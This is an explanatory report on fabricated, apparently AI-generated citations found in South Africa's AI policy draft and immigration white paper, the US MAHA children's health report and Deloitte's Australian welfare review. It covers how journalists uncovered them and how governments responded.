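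The panel does not write the policy. Jeanette Morwane, the department's acting deputy director-general, told MPs that it advises the minister, who takes its recommendations to a team in the department for redrafting. Mzekandaba lists its tasks:

- Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound, whether the evidence for them is adequate, and whether they match international practice and a framing document from the department.
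- Identify sections to revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
- Recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
- Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
- Review the finished redraft and say whether it reflects the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

The last of these is the most useful safeguard because it lets people outside the department object before the redraft goes to Cabinet. Its success depends partly on the department publishing the panel's opinion, which the list of tasks does not require.

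Replacing the fictitious sources is an odder job. Policy is usually decided after reading the evidence, but here the panel has to find evidence for positions the department has already taken. There may be nothing to replace, because the text never cited the five published examples of these sources. The panel would do more good by asking which of the draft's proposals have any supporting evidence, which its first task allows.

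The framing document also limits the panel's independence. It comes from the department and sets out the government's priorities, legal principles and policy direction for the review. The government is entitled to choose its direction, but a panel that has to measure the draft against that document is less free to conclude that the direction is wrong.

MPs also questioned how Malatsi had chosen the members, what the panel would cost, and why he preferred a small group to a colloquium with many interested parties. He replied that the members would work without pay and that the department would cover only logistics, such as transport and venues. He said he had looked for a mix of academic, governance, technology and cybersecurity skills and wanted a group of manageable size. The members also had to declare conflicts of interest. Morwane said the department would still consult others outside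 the panel.

Some MPs asked why the department needed outsiders when it had experts of its own. On whether government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He hoped officials would learn from working with the panel. Rendani Mbuvha, an AI specialist at Wits, had called in April for urgent training so that policymakers understand what the technology can and can't do, according to The Citizen.

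### From January to March 2027

Malatsi chose to revise the withdrawn draft rather than start over. He argued that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" before News24's story. That is true, but the public had had only two weeks to read the draft, and critics such as Masie had already attacked its basic approach.

The Citizen gives the department's timetable as it stood in May:

- **May and June 2026:** set up the panel and brief its members.
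- **July and August:** the panel reviews the draft and consolidates its advice.
- **September:** the department finishes drafting.
- **October:** the panel carries out its final review.
- **November and December:** Cabinet considers the redraft.
- **January 2027:** the department publishes it for comment.

Malatsi also wanted the final policy by 31 March 2027, the end of the financial year. This was always optimistic. The first draft was open for comment for two months, and a similar period starting in January would have left at most a few weeks to read the responses, revise the text and return to Cabinet.

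By September, the plan had slipped. Schutters reported that the minister was now committed to putting the new draft, which the public had not yet seen, before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. In May, that had been the deadline for a finished policy.

*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) confirmed at the end of October that the redraft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. The team does not appear to have announced whether it met its November deadline. If Cabinet approves the redraft in late March and the department takes about two weeks to publish it, as it did in 2026, the public will see the new version in April 2027, a year after the first. A final policy would then be unlikely before the second half of 2027.

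In October, an official said the department would keep the redraft confidential until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Draft policies usually follow this order, and the first draft did too. But readers outside government caught the false references in that draft. They can't check the redraft while it is confidential, so the panel is meant to do so. Its seven members are unpaid, and checking references is slow and dull, so the department would be unwise to leave the job to them alone.

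In mid-November, while the department was still redrafting the policy, Malatsi joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley (Patel, 2026, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*). When the committee sought an update later that month, the officials responsible for the redraft told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Confidentiality before Cabinet approval may be the reason, though that would not stop officials from reporting on progress and dates, as they had in May.

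The committee was by then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Unlike the policy, an Act would be binding law.

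## The Home Affairs immigration white paper

On 30 April 2026, the Department of Home Affairs announced two suspensions after News24 found fabricated citations in its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. Jordan-Dyani suspended two officials over the AI policy the same day. A white paper sets out settled government policy before legislation. Cabinet had approved this one about a month earlier, whereas the AI policy was still a draft when Malatsi withdrew it.

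### What the white paper changes

Home affairs minister Leon Schreiber, like Malatsi, belongs to the DA. According to UCT Libraries' *Cabinet approved the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2026), the white paper aims to merge the country's Citizenship, Immigration and Refugees Acts into one law.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Minister Leon Schreiber welcomes Cabinet approval of revised White Paper* describes the main reforms. The most disputed is the "first safe country" rule. South Africa would refuse asylum to anyone who has refugee status or other lawful protection in another country, or who passed through a safe country on the way. Each year, the minister would decide which countries count as safe, choosing from those that have ratified the 1951 Refugee Convention. The annual decision is meant to reduce the risk of refoulement (sending refugees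 back to a place where they face persecution).

The paper proposes a points system for people who apply for citizenship on economic grounds, so years of residence alone would no longer be enough. Applications would open once a year, and a new Citizenship Advisory Panel would advise on them. A child with at least one South African parent would still be a citizen from birth.

Moyo (2026) reports in *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’* that the paper also proposes new visa categories for remote and skilled workers, and a digital population register with biometric data. Dear South Africa, a platform that collects public comments on policy, pointed out that the register would be compulsory for everyone in the country, including citizens.

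Sources disagree on when Cabinet approved the paper. TechCentral's *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references* (2026) gives 3 April, but the approved text that accompanies the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *South Africa* (2026) is dated 26 March in its file name. The later date may be that of the minister's announcement, which referred to "last week's Cabinet approval".

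### What News24 found in the reference list

News24 faulted 102 of the 148 references, or 69%, compared with at least six of 67 in the AI policy. *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (Mokwena, 2026) describes the 102 as impossible to verify or trace. *Home Affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research* (Bettencourt) calls them "completely fake". Both took the figure from News24, so neither confirms it independently, and the department has not given its own number.

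"Completely fake" is too strong. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) gives a fuller summary of what News24 found, with several kinds of fault:

- **Untraceable works:** some references, including several academic titles, match nothing.
- **Untraceable official reports:** the list credits reports to international institutions, but the details lead to no such report and the links go to pages that do not exist.
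- **Merged references:** some entries run two sources together, and neither can be found.
- **Wrong details:** some titles are real but have the wrong authors and the wrong publication date.

The works in the last group exist, so not all of the 102 references with serious faults are to invented works. Legalbrief does not say how many fall into each group. Even if half were real works with wrong details, the other 51 would still make up a third of the list, a much larger share than in the AI policy.

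A dead link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because institutions often reorganise their websites. But a real report from an international body usually turns up in a search for its title, and the cited reports did not.

The evidence that AI produced the list is strong but circumstantial. The department called the references "apparent" AI hallucinations. It did not name a tool or say that anyone had admitted using one, whereas the two suspended officials in Malatsi's department had acknowledged using ChatGPT. Human carelessness could explain a few wrong dates and dead links, but it is unlikely to explain a list in which two-thirds of the entries are faulty, many of them with plausible titles that match no real work.

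### Did officials add the list afterward?

The Department of Home Affairs said in a 30 April statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, that an initial internal review had found that the text of the white paper cites none of the references. The department inferred from this that someone had generated the list and attached it "after the fact", and concluded that the false references did not materially affect the policy.

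The first inference is plausible but unproven. A list the text never cites could also be background reading that officials compiled while writing. Saved versions of the document would show when the list first appeared, but the department did not mention any. Its wording was suitably tentative ("it seems"), and it left the question of how the references got there to an independent investigation.

The department also did not say whether the list was attached before or after Cabinet approved the paper. If it was attached before, ministers were not told that the apparent research base of the document they approved was largely false. If someone added it later, the department published something Cabinet had not seen. That would clear Cabinet of missing the problem but raise the question of who can alter an approved white paper.

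The conclusion that the policy is unaffected is correct in the narrow sense that the text never refers to the reference list, so deleting the list doesn't change the wording. The department also said that the text "continues to accurately reflect the government's position". This is true because Cabinet adopted the white paper, but it doesn't show that there is good evidence for that position.

The department's statement also does not address whether officials used AI to write the white paper's text. One of the two suspended officials was involved in the drafting, and someone who would use a model to produce a reference list might also use it to write paragraphs. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the department had not ruled it out when it vouched for the text.

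If the department is right that someone generated the reference list after the text was finished, the whole list is misleading, including the 46 entries that News24 did not fault. Readers expect a reference list to show which sources were consulted for the text, and this one would not, even where the works are real. The department offered its explanation as reassurance, but it implies that someone made a finished policy appear to be based on research that had not informed it.

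### What the policy did rest on

According to the paper's executive summary, which the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative reproduces, the proposals started from an earlier white paper that Cabinet approved in April 2024 on condition that the department obtain a legal opinion before carrying it out. The coalition government that took office later that year added its own priorities, including digital services and the reforms of Operation Vulindlela, a government programme to remove obstacles to economic growth.

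The first safe country rule is older than the suspect reference list. It was already in the 2024 paper, which the previous minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, presented to the press (*Release of Final White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection*). The DA (2026) has said that the revised paper gives effect to its own core policies, although it can't claim sole authorship of the asylum rule because Motsoaledi is an ANC politician. The rule's earlier appearance and the DA's statement both support the department's view that the main proposals did not come from the false references.

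Legal advice clearly shaped the paper. The 2024 version proposed withdrawing from the 1951 Refugee Convention. South Africa's foreign ministry opposed this on diplomatic grounds, and lawyers advised that withdrawal would achieve nothing because the Bill of Rights contains much the same protections. The revised draft dropped the proposal, according to Fasken's *Draft Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2026). A separate legal opinion concluded that the government may not impose a blanket ban on work by asylum seekers where work is their only way to avoid destitution.

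The Department of Home Affairs (2025) also invited public comments on the revised draft from 12 December 2025. Acts Online's *Revised White Paper on Citizenship and Immigration Published for Comment* (2025) records that the department extended the deadline from 31 January to 15 February 2026. The department held meetings in all nine provinces and received thousands of submissions. The executive summary claims that officials "rigorously analysed" every submission, but Cabinet approved the final version about six weeks after comments closed, which left little time for that work.

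The consultation shows what people thought of the draft, not whether it will work, and it was not an endorsement. Of the 5,622 people who answered Dear South Africa's question about the draft, 4,316 opposed it and 621 supported it outright. These respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent the public. But according to the executive summary, the points system and the first safe country rule "remain firm as the sovereign prerogative of the State", and BusinessTech's *Massive changes coming for visa and immigration rules in South Africa* (2026) found the draft's main principles largely unchanged in the approved version. The last round of comments seems to have affected how the government would carry out its plans more than the plans themselves.

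In describing the paper's origins, the executive summary mentions hardly any research on migration. Critics had raised this before anyone questioned the references. According to an article from the Oxford Department of International Development, the first version of the earlier white paper offered "impractical solutions to imagined issues" and ignored the benefits of immigration. Alan Hirsch, in *Comments on Department of Home Affairs ‘Draft Revised White Paper’*, was more favourable to the December draft. He welcomed its institutional reforms, digital modernisation and clearer routes to residence and citizenship, but wanted more detail on the points system, the use of biometric data and the state's capacity to carry out the plans.

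Real evidence would have been most useful for the asylum rule. Ampofo-Anti (2026), in *Rights organisations criticise proposed refugee law*, reports a warning from the Scalabrini Centre, which assists refugees and migrants, that the rule could erode refugee protection and affect African asylum seekers most. Research could help to establish whether the countries along the usual routes can protect the people South Africa turns away, but most of the works in the reference list could not be traced.

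The department is therefore probably right that the false references did not shape the policy, partly because published research seems to have played only a small part in it. Governments may base immigration policy on law and political choice, and many do. The problem is that the reference list suggested this policy relied more on research.

### Keeping the paper and suspending two officials

The department withdrew the reference list and kept the white paper. It apologised for an "unacceptable oversight" but did not promise a corrected list. Removing the list stops it from misleading anyone else, but also leaves readers without the real sources among its 148 references.

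Four days earlier, Malatsi had rejected his own department's defence that the false references did not affect the substance and withdrawn the whole AI policy. Home Affairs responded more mildly, although its reference list was far worse. The stage each document had reached probably explains much of the difference. Malatsi could withdraw a draft that was still open for comment and reissue it later, whereas withdrawing the white paper would have meant undoing a Cabinet decision and more than two years of work.

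On Thursday 30 April, the department placed a chief director on precautionary suspension. The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI ‘hallucinations’ found in policy paper* identifies this official as the head of the citizenship and immigration unit. A director who had worked on the drafting was to be suspended on Monday 4 May. The department did not say what either official was supposed to have done. It announced that it would add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

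According to Legalbrief, News24 had alerted the department to the false references. The department's statement mentions their "detection" but not who detected them.

### The review of documents since 2022

The department appointed two independent law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department has produced since 30 November 2022. The review is far more ambitious than anything Malatsi's department had announced.

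The department described that date as the release of the first large language model to the general public. TechCentral notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT that day. Earlier language models were already available, mostly to developers, but few officials are likely to have used them, so the cut-off is sensible. It also matches when Zhao and colleagues saw untraceable references begin to rise.

The period covers about three and a half years and includes both versions of the earlier white paper, from November 2023 and April 2024. The department's defence depends partly on those documents being a sound basis for the policy, so it would be much weaker if the reviewers found fabricated citations there too.

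The department did not say how the law firm would carry out the review. Looking up each reference is tedious but straightforward, and it would catch fabricated citations like those in the white paper. Checking whether real sources support the text takes much longer, and a document with no references would give the reviewers little to check. The department also set no deadline and did not commit to publishing the results.

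### No published findings and no bill

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the review's findings or the outcome of either disciplinary case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548* (2026) listed three reports in late November, all about the suspensions. The database depends on people submitting reports, so the lack of a recorded outcome is only weak evidence that none exists.

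On 30 November the department announced that it had dismissed four officials for serious misconduct after their appeals ended, and had given five others written warnings. The announcement was part of a wider campaign against corruption and misconduct that has led to 102 dismissals, coincidentally the same as the number of faulty references. SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) does not name the nine officials, describe what they did or mention the white paper, so it does not show whether either of the suspended officials was among them.

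The white paper remains government policy, but it has not changed the law. When Cabinet approved it, the department said it would start drafting the necessary legislation and take it to Parliament. The department does not appear to have introduced a bill since. In a statement from the Parliament of South Africa (2025), the home affairs committee had urged the department to bring its target date for the white paper forward from 2030 to 2027.

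Asylum policy is already being litigated. On 7 July 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled in a case involving the Scalabrini Centre about how the department processes asylum applications, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs takes action against disinformation campaign on Constitutional Court judgment* (2026). A law based on the white paper would probably be challenged too. Under the Constitution, a law may limit a right only if the limit is reasonable and justifiable, and judges consider whether the limit serves its purpose and whether a less restrictive measure could achieve it. To defend the first safe country rule, the government would need the kind of evidence that the white paper's reference list only appeared to supply.

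## The US MAHA report on children's health

In both South African documents, the known false references were in a list that the text never cited. The US government's report on children's health, published almost a year earlier, used footnotes that attached each false reference to a specific sentence. Readers can therefore compare each sentence before and after the government changed its source.

### What the report was for

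President Donald Trump created the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission on 13 February 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, chairs it. Its members include the agriculture and education secretaries and the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The executive order, *Establishing the President's Make America Healthy Again Commission* (White House, 2025), gave the Commission 100 days to assess the causes of chronic disease in children "using rigorous and transparent data". Within 180 days, it also had to produce a government-wide strategy based on the findings.

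The MAHA Commission's *The MAHA Report* (2025), released on 22 May, blames the rise in childhood disease on poor diet, chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medical treatment. The Commission called the report a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for policy, and Kennedy described the science as "gold-standard". The White House asked Congress for an extra $500 million for Kennedy's programme, according to NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025).

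The New York Times reported in *White House health report included fake citations* (2025) that the early copy given to reporters did not include the 522 footnotes. Researchers who spoke to the newspaper at that stage agreed with many of the report's points, such as its criticism of ultra-processed food. Doctors disputed others, especially the suggestion that routine childhood vaccines may be harmful.

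### How NOTUS checked the footnotes

Margaret Manto, a reporter at the nonprofit news site NOTUS, received a tip about the citations on Saturday 24 May. In *The Trump administration's report on kids' health cites made-up scientific studies* (2025), an NPR interview carried by WWNO, Manto said that looking up just a couple showed that they all needed checking. Manto and a colleague, Emily Kennard, spent five days checking the citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*. They searched for titles, looked through journals' contents pages and wrote to researchers named in the footnotes.

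On 29 May, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the cited works did not exist. It also found dozens of footnotes with broken links, missing or incorrect authors, or wrong issue numbers, and several real studies that the Commission had misread.

The article describes only four of the seven nonexistent papers in detail, which may be why Tuquero counts four nonexistent papers and three that the Commission misrepresented. Seven is the better number, because NOTUS repeated it in later coverage, after seeing the government replace all seven.

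Seven out of 522 citations is 1.3%, far below the share in either South African document. But the report relied on its sources much more heavily than those documents did, and the four papers that NOTUS described show how much could depend on a single footnote.

### Four papers that do not exist

Footnote 370 credits Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and two co-authors with a 2022 paper in JAMA Pediatrics on teenagers' mental health and substance use during the pandemic. The Commission cited it to support the claim that 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% symptoms of depression. Keyes told NOTUS that she and her colleagues had worked on the subject but had not written this paper. *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* (McDuffie and Benadjaoud, 2025) reports that the journal also confirmed the paper does not exist. The reference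 is convincing because its page numbers, 1226 to 1234, fall within the real issue, which runs from page 1160 to 1276. Keyes offered to help correct the report but did not know whom to contact.

The two papers on drug advertising mattered more to the argument. The Commission argued that television advertisements lead to unnecessary prescriptions, and cited several studies about adults. For children it relied on "two specific studies", which it called broadly illustrative of the problem:

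- **M. B. Shah and others, *Pediatrics*, 2008:** advertisements for ADHD drugs supposedly used vague lists of symptoms, and led parents to overestimate how common ADHD is and to ask for drugs inappropriately.
- **R. L. Findling and others, *Journal of Child and Adolescent Psychopharmacology*, 2009:** advertisements for antidepressants supposedly had much the same effect on the parents of teenagers.

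Neither paper appears in the journal named. Robert Findling is a real psychiatry professor, but a spokesperson for his university said he had not written the article. NOTUS found no Google Scholar profile for an ADHD researcher matching Shah. Without these papers, the passage had no evidence about children.

Footnote 420 lists the lung specialist Harold Farber as first author of a 2017 *Pediatrics* paper on the overprescribing of oral corticosteroids to children with asthma. The Commission cited it for an estimate that 25–40% of mild cases "are overprescribed". When NOTUS searched Google for the exact title, the only result was the MAHA report. Farber denied writing the paper or ever working with the other people listed.

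Farber had a second complaint, which correcting the reference would not have resolved. He had done similar research, but it covered one Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015. He said that using it to describe how American doctors prescribe in 2025 was "a tremendous leap of faith".

### Real studies, wrong details and wrong conclusions

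Some of the worst footnotes cite real studies. The Commission wrote that evening screen time delays children's production of melatonin, the hormone that prepares the body for sleep, by up to an hour and a half. One of its sources was a study by Mariana Figueiro, which the footnote lists as a *Pediatrics* article with a title ending "in college students and children". Figueiro told NOTUS that the study appeared in a different journal and tested college students, not children. If she is right, the words "and children" are probably not in the real title, and they make the study appear to support a claim about children that it cannot support.

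Joanne McKenzie, a biostatistician, found that the report used a review she had worked on to support the claim that therapy alone is at least as effective as psychiatric medicine. The review compared antidepressants with one another and with placebo, and did not cover therapy.

The New York Times found an error that a reader could catch without opening any source. The Commission blamed the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual for a fortyfold rise in children's diagnoses of bipolar disorder and ADHD between 1994 and 2003, but that edition came out in 2013. The figure seems to come from a 2007 study, which found such a rise for bipolar disorder but did not mention an increase in ADHD.

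The newspaper also traced two garbled references to real works. One cited a 2005 article on drug advertising in The Lancet, but its title belonged to an opinion piece that another author had published in a different journal five years earlier. The other named the wrong journal for a paper on sleep by Thirumagal Kanagasabai, omitted one of the researchers and added someone who had not worked on it. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, a news item in the medical journal BMJ, credits The Times with finding two more nonexistent papers. If Dyer means these two, "nonexistent" is too strong, because both works exist.

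A Washington Post story, also available in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, analysed all the report's footnotes. Nearly half contained links, and at least 21 of those were dead. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, though repetition is not in itself an error.

All four of the invented papers that NOTUS described are in the chapters on children's behaviour and on medical treatment. The Lancet reference and the two false papers on children and advertising are the last three footnotes in the report. The chapter on chemicals may have been sounder. A reviewer wrote in an annotated copy hosted by the University of California, San Francisco, that a spot check had found the chapter's references "generally correct".

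### Did a chatbot supply the references?

The best textual evidence of AI use is "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in its output. An early copy of the report, marked as a draft, has the string attached to the link in footnote 2. The Post found another instance on a link to a New York Times product review of baby formula, and called the string a definitive sign that someone had used AI to collect the research.

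The string shows that those references passed through ChatGPT, but a person could have found the sources and asked ChatGPT only to format them. Footnote 2 cites a real report by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, and the product review is also real. Neither tagged reference is one of the four invented papers that NOTUS described.

Another possible sign of chatbot use in the early copy is a footnote to a government page on ADHD, which has an empty pair of square brackets in the middle of its web address, followed by a second address in round brackets. Links are written this way in Markdown, a simple formatting language that chatbots commonly use. People use Markdown too, so the brackets are weaker evidence than "oaicite".

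The errors themselves are more direct evidence that a model was used. The report cites a U.S. News & World Report article on school recess twice, once crediting it to A. Mlynek and once to S. Spiegel. Kate Rix wrote it, and neither Mlynek nor Spiegel appears to be a reporter there. A few footnotes earlier, two consecutive entries give the same title, journal and year for a paper on recess but list different authors. Someone copying from the article would be unlikely to get two different names, but a model filling in a missing author can easily produce a new one each time.

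Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, recognised the pattern from other cases. In Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts*, he said it was impossible to know definitively whether the government had used AI. He was more concerned that the Commission had published the false citations, whatever their origin.

Officials did not settle whether the Commission had used AI. When reporters asked, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the health department. The department had referred questions from the news agency AFP to the White House, according to Jusoor Post's *US edits 'Make America Healthy Again' report after citing nonexistent studies*. The department's spokesperson Emily Hilliard did not answer The New York Times's question about where the false references had come from. NPR reports that Kennedy also refused to say who had written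 the report.

The officials' refusal to answer is not evidence of AI use, although they had every reason to give an innocent explanation if they had one. Someone almost certainly used ChatGPT for some of the references, and a language model probably generated the missing papers, but the US government does not appear to have confirmed either. South Africa's communications department, by contrast, told Parliament within a month of the policy's withdrawal that its officials had used ChatGPT.

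### "Formatting issues"

Leavitt told reporters on 29 May that the report had "some formatting issues" that did "not negate the substance", and that the government would update it. She also expressed complete confidence in Kennedy and his team. The health department described the problems as "minor citation and formatting errors". South African officials first reacted similarly to News24's questions, but their minister overruled them within two days.

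A misplaced comma or a broken link is a formatting error, but a citation to a paper that nobody wrote is not. Calley Means, an adviser to Kennedy who helped to coordinate the report, offered a more serious defence, telling ABC News that the "underlying data and conclusions are correct". His claim can be tested, at least for the parts of the report whose sources changed.

The government had begun correcting the published report's footnotes before the story broke. NOTUS found that five citations in the version online earlier that week included notes of changes made on Tuesday 27 May, such as repaired links and corrected authors. The seven nonexistent works were still in the references on Thursday.

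On Thursday the White House replaced the file again, removing the notes about earlier corrections and leaving the new ones unmarked. Copies in the Wayback Machine show that a batch of changes were made between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. One of the "oaicite" tags disappeared in the early afternoon and the other that evening, and editing continued into the night. The epidemiologist David Michaels told NOTUS that noting corrections is basic practice for scientific journals.

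By the time NOTUS compared the versions, officials had altered or replaced at least 18 citations. All seven false ones were gone. Officials had replaced five with completely different works and two with real studies by the same authors, according to Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*. AFP found that they had replaced one supposed piece of research with a New York Times article.

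Some of the replacement citations had new problems. Officials replaced the review that McKenzie said had not studied therapy with an overview by the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers. Cuijpers told NOTUS that the overview covers adults and cannot be used for adolescents, and that there is no evidence that therapy works better than antidepressants for them. One of the recess footnotes now cited a real study of how 8- and 9-year-olds behave in class when they have daily recess. The report cited it for the claim that recess has declined since the 1970s, which the study did not examine.

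### What happened to the asthma claim

The original report cited the paper that Farber did not write for its estimate that 25–40% of mild asthma cases "are overprescribed". Officials replaced it with a real article from the same journal and year, Farber's study of the Texas Medicaid programme. They also rewrote the sentence, and the new version, quoted by Tuquero, refers only to "evidence of overprescription" of oral corticosteroids for mild asthma.

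The new sentence is better because it names the drugs concerned, which the original did not, and cites a study that exists. It also drops the percentages, which suggests that officials could not find a source for them. The deletion was a change of substance, whatever the health department called it, because the Commission had published a precise national estimate of how often doctors overtreat children and removed it a week later.

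Before the correction, Farber had told NOTUS that his Texas findings could not describe the whole country. When officials made the correction, they cited those findings in a sentence that mentioned neither Texas nor Medicaid. Farber objected again, saying that doctors both overprescribe and underprescribe asthma drugs and that the challenge is to get the amount right.

The figures on teenage anxiety and depression barely changed, because a brief from the health research organisation KFF gives 21% and 17%, within the ranges that the Commission had printed. The early copy already cites that brief a few pages later for a different claim. The claims about advertising became weaker. The report now says only that advertisements for ADHD drugs "potentially" mislead parents. The sentence on antidepressants no longer mentions vague symptom lists or inappropriate requests, and instead reports a belief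 that advertising encourages teenagers to use more psychiatric drugs. Its new source is a 2006 study with data from 1994 to 2001.

Means was therefore right about the mental health figures, but not about the asthma estimate or the effects of advertising on parents. In each case, officials wrote the claim first and looked for a source afterward. A replacement citation can repair a claim only if the new source's findings support it.

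### The strategy that followed

Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, said the government should junk the report because "you can't believe what's in it". That is harsh on the document as a whole, since most of its footnotes led to real works. But readers had reason to distrust any given footnote, because they couldn't tell which were sound without looking them up.

The administration kept the report and moved on to the strategy, which was due in mid-August under Trump's order. The Commission released it on 9 September 2025. The introduction to the MAHA Commission's *Make Our Children Healthy Again Strategy* repeats the order's requirement that the strategy build on the report's findings. The strategy promised faster research into chronic disease, healthier food in schools and another look at childhood vaccination, according to The Washington Post's *What's in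 the White House's 'Make Our Children Healthy Again' report* (2025).

The strategy departed from the assessment in ways that the false citations do not explain. It proposed no restrictions on ultra-processed foods or common pesticides. Scientific American's *A 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Goes Easy on the Food Industry* found that the strategy replaced the assessment's criticism of food companies with a long list of research questions. Yet outside scientists had been most inclined to agree with the Commission on diet and chemicals. Politics is a likelier reason for the change than doubts about the evidence, since farmers who support Trump had complained about the assessment's treatment of crop chemicals.

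### The order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025, the day after the assessment came out, Trump signed an executive order on the quality of government science. The official text, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 29 May, by coincidence the day of the NOTUS story. According to a White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), such science must be reproducible, transparent and falsifiable, go through unbiased peer review, and be clear about errors and uncertainties.

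The assessment failed this test. It cited studies that do not exist, so nobody can reproduce or falsify their findings. Changing footnotes without marking the changes was not transparent, and calling an invented paper a formatting issue did not communicate the error clearly. The Commission itself had complained that drug companies distort the medical literature and had recommended that the NIH spend more on repeating studies to check their results.

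The summary's criteria do not mention AI or reference checking, which governments later addressed in separate rules. The order required federal agencies to make new and existing work comply, which should cover the health department's part in the assessment. But the only past work it singled out for review was the Biden administration's. E&E News' *Trump orders major revamp of agencies' handling of scientific research* reports that agencies had to re-examine regulations and other actions from Biden's presidency, which ended four months before the Commission published its report.

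## Deloitte's welfare report for the Australian government

No US official confirmed that AI had supplied the false references in the MAHA report, but Deloitte admitted in writing that AI had supplied those in its review of an Australian welfare system. The admission came eleven days after a journalist first asked about the review. Two government departments have since released much of the correspondence under freedom of information law. It shows which AI tools Deloitte's staff used, for which tasks, and whom the firm told.

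### The system under review

People on unemployment benefits in Australia have "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't meet them. Software suspends their payments automatically, and repeated failures can lead to a reduced or cancelled payment. According to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, who want the suspensions stopped, there were nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first three months of 2025. They affected more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people who had obligations at the time.

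The secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused one type of payment cancellation on 4 July 2024, but the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments after that, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. In November, DEWR staff told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that some cancellations may have been unlawful.

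Under an earlier scheme known as robodebt, the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded the case in November 2019.

On 23 December 2024, DEWR hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the framework independently. Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* describes the central question as whether the rules in the software could be traced to the law and policies behind them. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a much longer final report dated 4 July.

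Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system operated lawfully, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement from the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations. Deloitte also found poor documentation and undetected defects in the software.

### The department's check of the links

DEWR staff looked at the references before the report was final. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a list of twelve "initial formatting issues" that an assistant director sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Nine were broken links, mostly caused by a stray space in the address, and the other three concerned page numbers.

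Somebody had evidently clicked on the links, but the invented books and journal articles were cited in the usual legal style, without links, so this check could not catch them. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) cites one of the invented books in its second footnote.

### What Christopher Rudge noticed

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found fabricated citations that the department had missed and alerted the Australian Financial Review. The report repeatedly cited a nonexistent book about Centrelink, the welfare agency, and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Rudge's university.

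On 22 August 2025 the newspaper asked DEWR and Deloitte about four works. Crawford had confirmed that she wrote neither of the two books credited to her. She had published blog posts with similar titles and, in 2017, a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Deloitte replied the same day with a list of "corrected" references.

| Work cited in the report | Problem | Deloitte's proposed replacement |
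|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | No such book | A chapter that Crawford co-wrote in *The Automated State* (2021) |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | No such book | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), which Crawford co-edited |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | No such article | Adams's 2014 article on the information commissioner's office, plus a 2008 article by two other authors |
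| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Wrong title | Carney's real article in the same issue of the same journal |

The Carney reference is a garbled version of a real one. The reference to the Centrelink book may be too, since the replacement chapter has the same publisher and year. But six footnotes in the final report cite the book, each with a different page range, and those page numbers cannot have come from the book because it does not exist.

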